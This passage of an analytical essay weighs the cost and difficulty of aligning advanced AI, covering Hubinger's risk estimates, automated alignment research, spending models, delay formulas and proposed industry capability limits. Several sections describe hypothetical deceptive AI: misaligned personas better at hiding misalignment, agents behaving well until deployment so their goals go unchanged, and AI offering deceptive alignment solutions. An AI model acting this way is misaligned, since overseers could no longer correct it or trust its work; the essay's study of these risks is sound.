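He lowered the first figure because much larger pretrained models have continued to behave like predictors of text, with no goals of their own.

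A persona is a character the model imitates. Hubinger thinks misbehaviour such as blackmail comes from characters resembling the AIs in fiction. A weak model can also imitate a real superintelligence, but only badly, so training favours other characters. As the model improves, it can imitate a superintelligence well enough for training to favour that character instead. If that character is misaligned, it may be much better at hiding its misalignment.

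A reader replying to Hubinger disagreed, arguing that misaligned personas come from human writing, so they are human-level and shouldn't become much harder to detect. This is plausible for personas that a model copies from fiction, but Hubinger is worried about personas it works out for itself.

The largest risk on Hubinger's list comes from training AI to do jobs such as running a company for years. Money and influence help with almost any such job, so training rewards a model for seeking them. With enough training, the model may become an agent with lasting goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well until deployment, so that nobody changed those goals. Further training would not correct them, because the model's behaviour would already earn full reward. He wrote that developers had done little training of this kind, so the good behaviour of current models is no evidence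 about this risk.

If the three sources are independent, his latest figures imply a 29 to 39% chance that at least one is catastrophic. If they tend to occur together, the chance could be as low as 20 to 25%. These figures are one researcher's estimates, and they leave out the separate problem of evaluating work that people can't understand.

Present successes should make us more hopeful only if they would be less likely in a world where alignment is hard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy, and that models as well behaved as today's would appear 95% of the time if it is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard. Seeing such models should raise the 40% only to about 44%. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, warning that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists.

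David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has changed his mind much more. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He and Hubinger both think current models are fairly well aligned, but Hubinger sees this as weaker evidence about later models than Dalrymple does.

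Hubinger proposes a response similar to Apollo's rehearsals. Researchers would build models with known faults, called model organisms, and use them to test whole training procedures. Developers might eventually have to trust a procedure without being able to check the finished model, and Hubinger expects these earlier tests to provide their best evidence.

### Leike's shortcut: a researcher as good as people

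Leike thinks developers can avoid much of this difficulty, because they need only an AI they can trust to do alignment research as well as people do. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that alignment researchers should be able to follow the AI's work because it is in their own field. He says that if humans could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, an AI that does research at their level could too.

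Leike sees signs that such a system is close. Starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's models have passed the research brainstorming interview that his team gives to job candidates. Researchers can score progress in several areas, for example using PGR for weak-to-strong training or AI attackers for security measures. Leike is not very worried that models behave well only when they suspect a test. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more suspicious, the model became less suspicious and less misaligned.

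If Leike is right, developers have to pay to align a human-level system, which current methods may nearly be able to do, and then to run it. The automated researchers in earlier experiments were cheap, but they worked on problems that people had already defined. If superintelligence can be aligned at all, nobody can say how many hours automated researchers would need to do it.

People may also be unable to check the work fast enough. Suppose alignment takes as much work as Apollo, 3.5 million person-years, and a developer runs 100,000 AI researchers at ten times human speed. The AIs could finish in three and a half years. But if people had to spend one hour checking every hundred person-hours of work the AIs did, the checking would take 35,000 person-years, or 35 years for a thousand human researchers.

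Hubinger supports automating alignment research but gives several reasons why it doesn't replace human work on the hard problems. Automation is gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when those problems arise. The automated researcher must itself be aligned, and that might require solving some of the hard problems first. People who have never worked on them won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. In a race, there may also be too little time to leave everything until the end.

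Yudkowsky and Soares altogether reject the plan of having an AI solve alignment. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that an AI able to do this would understand intelligence so well that it would already be capable of dangerous deception, and people couldn't reliably tell its honest solutions from its deceptive ones. People might catch some bad solutions and ask for others, but when they stop finding flaws, the solution may just be too complicated for them to check.

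Leike's argument is stronger if alignment research consists mostly of experiments. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes much of it as ordinary science, but warns that some of it may be especially hard to evaluate. Companies will want better ways to judge difficult work in many fields, and alignment research could benefit from what they learn. But those methods may arrive only after AI progress has accelerated.

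### Mistakes that every copy makes

Even an honest automated researcher can be wrong. As a reader of Leike's post objected, having models repeat their results won't reveal an error that every copy makes.

Suppose an AI reviewer misses one research flaw in five. If five reviewers' errors were independent, all five would miss the same flaw only 0.03% of the time. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and 5% of flaws are undetectable to every copy. Each reviewer could still miss 20% overall, but the five together would miss about 5%, more than 150 times as many as with independent errors. Adding a thousand more copies wouldn't reduce this below 5%. The developer would need reviewers with different blind spots, such as people or very different models.

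The reader also objects that all research involves uncertain judgments. Checking every one of them would cancel much of the saving from automation.

The reader expected these errors to become more common as well. Human examples now guide a model's judgment, since people have written many clear proofs and drawn many good graphs. Once models work beyond human ability, there will be fewer such examples, so developers will rely more on the preferences of people who only partly understand the outputs they are comparing.

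This is a serious objection to expecting automated research to solve alignment for a predictable price. Automated research could still be useful, because people can test many of its results directly. But for claims that only other copies of the model can assess, more spending may produce more agreement without making the claims more reliable.

### Spending as a chance of success

Without a known method, a developer can still ask how much each budget would raise its chance of success. Let *w*ᵢ be the probability that alignment has difficulty *i*, and *P*ᵢ(*s*, *t*) the chance of solving a problem of that difficulty with spending *s* in time *t*. The overall chance of success is the sum of

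*w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*s*, *t*)

over all the levels of difficulty. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Difficulty | Probability | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering | 40% | $1 billion and one year |
| Large programme | 30% | $100 billion and five years |
| Discovery | 20% | At least $1 billion; then a 10% chance each year, however much more anyone spends |
| Impossible | 10% | Nothing would work |

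The average of the two known prices, weighted by their probabilities, is about $43 billion. Spending that much would achieve no more than spending $1 billion, because it is still too little for the large programme. The average also ignores the 30% of cases in which no sum guarantees a solution. If we count an impossible problem as having an infinite price, the average is infinite too, even though $1 billion would be enough 40% of the time.

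The chance of success shows more clearly what the money buys:

| Spending | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| $100 billion | 43.8% | 83.0% |

The extra $99 billion raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points over ten years, but it makes no difference over two, because the large programme can't finish in that time. Time and money are therefore worth much more together than either is alone, though neither helps if the problem is impossible.

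"Success" here means that the method works, but the developer may not be able to tell whether it does. Suppose the developer spends $1 billion over two years and its model then passes every available test. If the tests can't distinguish a real solution from a false one, launching the model carries a 56.2% chance of failure. A test that exposed false solutions would let the developer stop before launch and lose only its money and the use of the system, though it wouldn't make alignment easier. On these figures, such a test would prevent more disasters than the extra $99 billion would in ten years.

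### Does risk fall steadily with effort?

Greenblatt thinks effort greatly affects risk, which he calls "very elastic to how much people try" in a passage that Transformer quotes. This fits the wide gap between his takeover estimates for the best- and worst-supported plans. In economics, elasticity compares percentage changes, such as how much risk falls when effort doubles. If doubling the effort halves the risk, a developer benefits from each extra safeguard, even if nobody ever finds a complete solution.

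In the invented example, by contrast, doubling the budget from $2 billion to $4 billion doesn't change the risk. Greenblatt's view is more realistic if safety comes from many separate precautions, as *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* recommends. The example is more realistic if those precautions share a weakness or all depend on a discovery that nobody has made. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability, so extra effort might reduce the risk a lot at first and less later.

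How much effort is enough also depends on how much risk people will accept. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. According to Transformer, he said that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to what people accept from other dangers, such as nuclear reactors. If every doubling of effort halves the risk, a millionfold reduction takes about 20 doublings, or a million times the original effort. A developer could then know exactly how much spending reduces risk and still be unable to afford to meet the standard.

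## How many months would the cost take, and could a careful developer keep pace?

When an alignment method has a known cost, we can convert that cost into time. Suppose two developers have the same ideas and budget, but alignment makes every result cost one of them *f* times as much. If progress lets both do *g* times as much each year, they can do *g*^(*t*/12) times as much after *t* months. The careful developer reaches its competitor's present level when this number equals *f*, so

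delay in months = 12 × ln *f* / ln *g*.

If *g* is 4, a method that doubles costs sets the developer back six months, and one that multiplies them by ten sets the developer back about 20 months. If *g* is 13, the delays are about 3.2 and 10.8 months. The competitor keeps improving, but the careful developer stays the same number of months behind as long as *f* and *g* don't change.

The conversion also works in reverse. A delay of *D* months is equivalent to multiplying costs by

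*g*^(*D*/12).

A six-month safety review is therefore like a twofold cost when *g* is 4 and a 3.6-fold cost when *g* is 13. Faster progress shortens the delay from proportional costs, such as extra computing, but makes a fixed delay more damaging. It therefore makes the alignment tax harder to bear if the tax is mostly serial time, as Yudkowsky argued.

### Choosing a growth rate

For running costs, *g* should measure how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Adding a critic and a judge of equal size to a finished product triples its running cost, which at that rate is a delay of 5.1 months. Having a natural language autoencoder describe everything a model writes would multiply the cost by about 500. After 29 months, a customer could buy the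 fully inspected model for what the uninspected model costs today, but the uninspected model would by then be about 500 times cheaper.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of this rate that range from a 3.23-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test to a 1,000-fold yearly fall for some levels of performance. A doubling of costs would take 7.1 months to offset at the slowest of these rates and 1.2 months at the fastest.

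Falling prices also help only with abilities that models already have. A company that wants the best model available can't wait for it to get cheaper, because a better one will have replaced it by then. To find out how far alignment sets back the most capable systems, we need to know how fast effective training compute grows. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective training compute as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and architectures.

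Two sources together give a rough estimate of how fast effective training compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Combining that with the 2.6-fold growth in capacity gives 4.9-fold growth in effective training compute a year. Using Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending instead gives 7.5-fold.

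Either figure could be quite wrong for a leading company. Patel and Han used very small training runs and fairly easy tests, and they had no access to companies' private methods. Spending on computing includes the cost of serving customers and leaves out any improvement in what a dollar of computing buys.

At 4.9-fold growth a year, the best results of weak-to-strong training, with a tax factor of about 1.3, would imply a delay of two months. The 2023 weak-to-strong result for reward models, with a factor of about 4,000, would imply a delay of more than five years.

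### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

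Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If progress in effective compute becomes twice as fast, a developer makes two years' progress in one. This squares *g*, so 4.9-fold annual growth becomes about 24-fold. The table shows what several growth rates would mean for a developer.

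| Measure of progress | Growth per year | Delay if costs double (months) | Delay if costs rise tenfold (months) | Cost factor of a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity | 2.6 | 8.7 | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's computing spending | 4 | 6.0 | 19.9 | 2.0 |
| Effective training compute, rough estimate | 4.9 | 5.2 | 17.4 | 2.2 |
| Price of a given benchmark score | 13 | 3.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
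| Effective training compute at twice the pace | 24 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 4.9 |

Cotra argues that doubling the rate of overall progress requires speeding up researchers much more than twofold. If chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress and the chip supply grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so tripling the rate of discovery might take nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find, she guesses that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. The company's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

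Others attribute less of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Counting that computing separately brings AI's share below half. On LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, the year it introduced reasoning models, even though AI agents were still poor at research. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same change arriving later. If so, it could be a one-time increase to a new steady rate, with no reason to expect further acceleration.

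This disagreement matters for forecasts of *g*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped progress up to 1.7 times its original pace. They expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. If AI eventually tripled the original pace, 4.9-fold growth would become 117-fold. A developer could then make up a tenfold cost in less than six months, but a six-month delay would be equivalent to an 11-fold cost.

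### The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining

METR found a sharper acceleration in data that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI had measured the pretraining loss (log-perplexity) of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

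Sevenfold faster progress in loss can't go directly into the formula. If effective compute had also grown seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale, its annual growth would have risen from 4.9-fold to about 68,000-fold. A developer could then make up for a doubling of costs in about three weeks, which is hard to believe.

Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. If OpenAI was catching up, the slope for 2026 overstates how fast pretraining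 will improve in a normal year.

Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR offered in a note of 5 December to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so better pretraining need not raise their scores straight away. For now, the loss data are a good reason to consider higher values of *g*, but not to choose a particular one.

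### When alignment work also speeds up

AI could also shorten the fixed delays. Suppose alignment takes six months of serial work and AI research progresses at the faster rate of 24-fold a year. If the alignment work doesn't speed up, the delay is equivalent to a 4.9-fold cost. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and people still need three months for the rest, the delay shrinks to 3.3 months, equivalent to about a 2.4-fold cost. That is still slightly worse than six months at the slower rate, which was equivalent to a 2.2-fold cost. The developer would be better off only if AI shortened the whole job to less than three months.

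Taking resources away from capabilities research has a different effect, because it reduces the rate of progress itself. In a formula that Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Moving 20% of the research compute to alignment multiplies the rate of software progress by 0.8^0.45, or about 0.90. The developer then loses more than a month of progress every year the arrangement lasts, which is much harder to absorb than a single delay of the same length.

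### How far ahead are the leading developers?

Whether a developer can delay without falling behind depends on its lead, the time its competitors would need to reach its present level. We can estimate its lead over a competitor by dividing the gap in their scores by the number of points the competitor gains in a year.

By this measure, the leads among top developers are very short. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 at the end of 2025, compared with 152.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses a recent trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's models on a related index. A competitor improving that fast would close the two-point gap in three and a half weeks, and one improving half as fast would take seven. The gap was smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so Google may not have been ahead. In November 2026,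 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index.

Companies also have unreleased models, so their lead can be longer than it appears from public scores. dprkay estimates that two unreleased versions of Anthropic's models differed from the public models of the same date by about three weeks of progress. This estimate covers only two pairs of related models, so a newer internal model could be much further ahead.

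The lead over developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is longer. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

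Even a developer with no serious corporate rivals can't delay indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If that continued, a two-year delay would leave a careful developer behind models that people could run at home.

### The condition for keeping pace

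A careful developer keeps pace if its total delay is no longer than its lead. If *L* is the lead in months and *D* is serial delay that doesn't overlap with other work, this means

12 × ln *f* / ln *g* + *D* ≤ *L*.

Three estimates give very different results at 4.9-fold growth. The low estimate assumes 20% more computing, similar to the overhead of OpenAI's monitoring, and no serial delay. The middle one adds a six-month delay, the top of Christiano's 2022 forecast for risks that look significant but subtle. The high one uses Yudkowsky's two-year minimum for long projects. The three leads are the 2025 gap between Google and OpenAI, the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the longest lead in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap.

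| Estimate | Total delay (months) | Lead of 0.8 months | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 | Falls behind | Keeps pace | Keeps pace |
| Middle | 7.4 | Falls behind | Falls behind | Keeps pace |
| High | 24 | Falls behind | Falls behind | Falls behind |

On these figures, even the low estimate is longer than the lead of a company that is less than a month ahead. A company with a three-month lead could absorb that delay and still have 1.6 months left for safety reviews or other holdups.

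The six months in the middle row is Christiano's prediction of how long developers would wait, not how long they would need to align superhuman AI. Kokotajlo thinks alignment would probably take more than a year. If he is right, a developer that waited only six months could keep pace but still release an unsafe system.

Faster progress doesn't necessarily make the condition easier to meet. If the competitor speeds up as well, it closes the same gap in ability in less time. Doubling the pace would cut the three-month lead to one and a half months. The 20% overhead would still fit within the lead, since it would take 0.7 months instead of 1.4, but the time left for serial delays would fall from 1.6 months to 0.8.

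### Costs that competitors share

The condition is too strict when competitors face some of the same delays, because the careful developer falls behind only by the difference. If every company has to monitor its agents to stop them from breaking into other people's systems, the delay in the low estimate doesn't put any of them behind. In the middle case, if a competitor paused for four months, the careful developer would be 3.4 months behind it instead of 7.4.

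Falling behind by a few months may also be tolerable if AI takes over the economy gradually, as Kokotajlo argued.

Benchmark scores can understate or overstate a developer's lead. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index. A company that relied on the index might think it had no lead to give up when it was ahead at the work it cared about.

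Theft could make a lead much shorter than one estimated from any benchmark. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. The developer would then have lost most of its lead before starting to use that lead for alignment.

### Limits that apply to every developer

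On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve people's freedom and control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

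A shared limit changes the condition for keeping pace. A careful developer that reaches the limit seven months after its competitor loses nothing if the limit stays in place for those seven months. If *S* is how long the limit holds the competitor back, the condition becomes

total delay − *S* ≤ *L*.

In the middle case, a company with a lead of 0.8 months would need the limit to hold its competitor back for at least 6.6 months, and in the high case for more than 23 months.

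OpenAI cites its own experience in arguing for shared rules. It said it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If all of a company's progress stopped for two weeks, the delay would be equivalent to a 6% increase in costs at 4.9-fold annual growth, or 13% at 24-fold. OpenAI paused only part of its work, so it may have lost less.

The proposal leaves out much of what a competitor would need to know before joining. According to Constantin, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Altman as saying that companies had already agreed, in a White House accord, to develop safety standards. He thought a discussion of perplexity could help them develop those standards.

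In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Altman and Brockman followed Pachocki (2026) and suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, since companies measure it before reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

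*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example that suggests how large this loophole could be. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. At 29 points a year, that difference equals about nine months of progress, assuming the two scales are comparable. A developer could stay within a limit on loss and still gain more months of progress than the middle estimate of the delay.

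Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. A company could use its scores to track its own progress, but a limit on all companies needs a test that gives the same result for equally capable models.

Lorica reports that Anthropic, in its reply, also worried that companies could use the time spent at a limit to find better ways to train models. Suppose one company spends six months at the limit on alignment while another improves its training methods at the 1.9-fold annual rate. When the limit rises, the second company's training will be about 1.4 times as efficient, equivalent to 2.4 months of progress at 4.9-fold annual growth. An agreement that limited only finished models would leave the careful company that far behind, so the agreement would also have to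 cover the research companies do while they wait.

Developers outside the agreement could keep going too. If the leading American companies all joined and the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not, the members would have about three months before an outsider reached their present level. They could stop competing with one another over alignment, but that lead would still limit the time they could spend on it.
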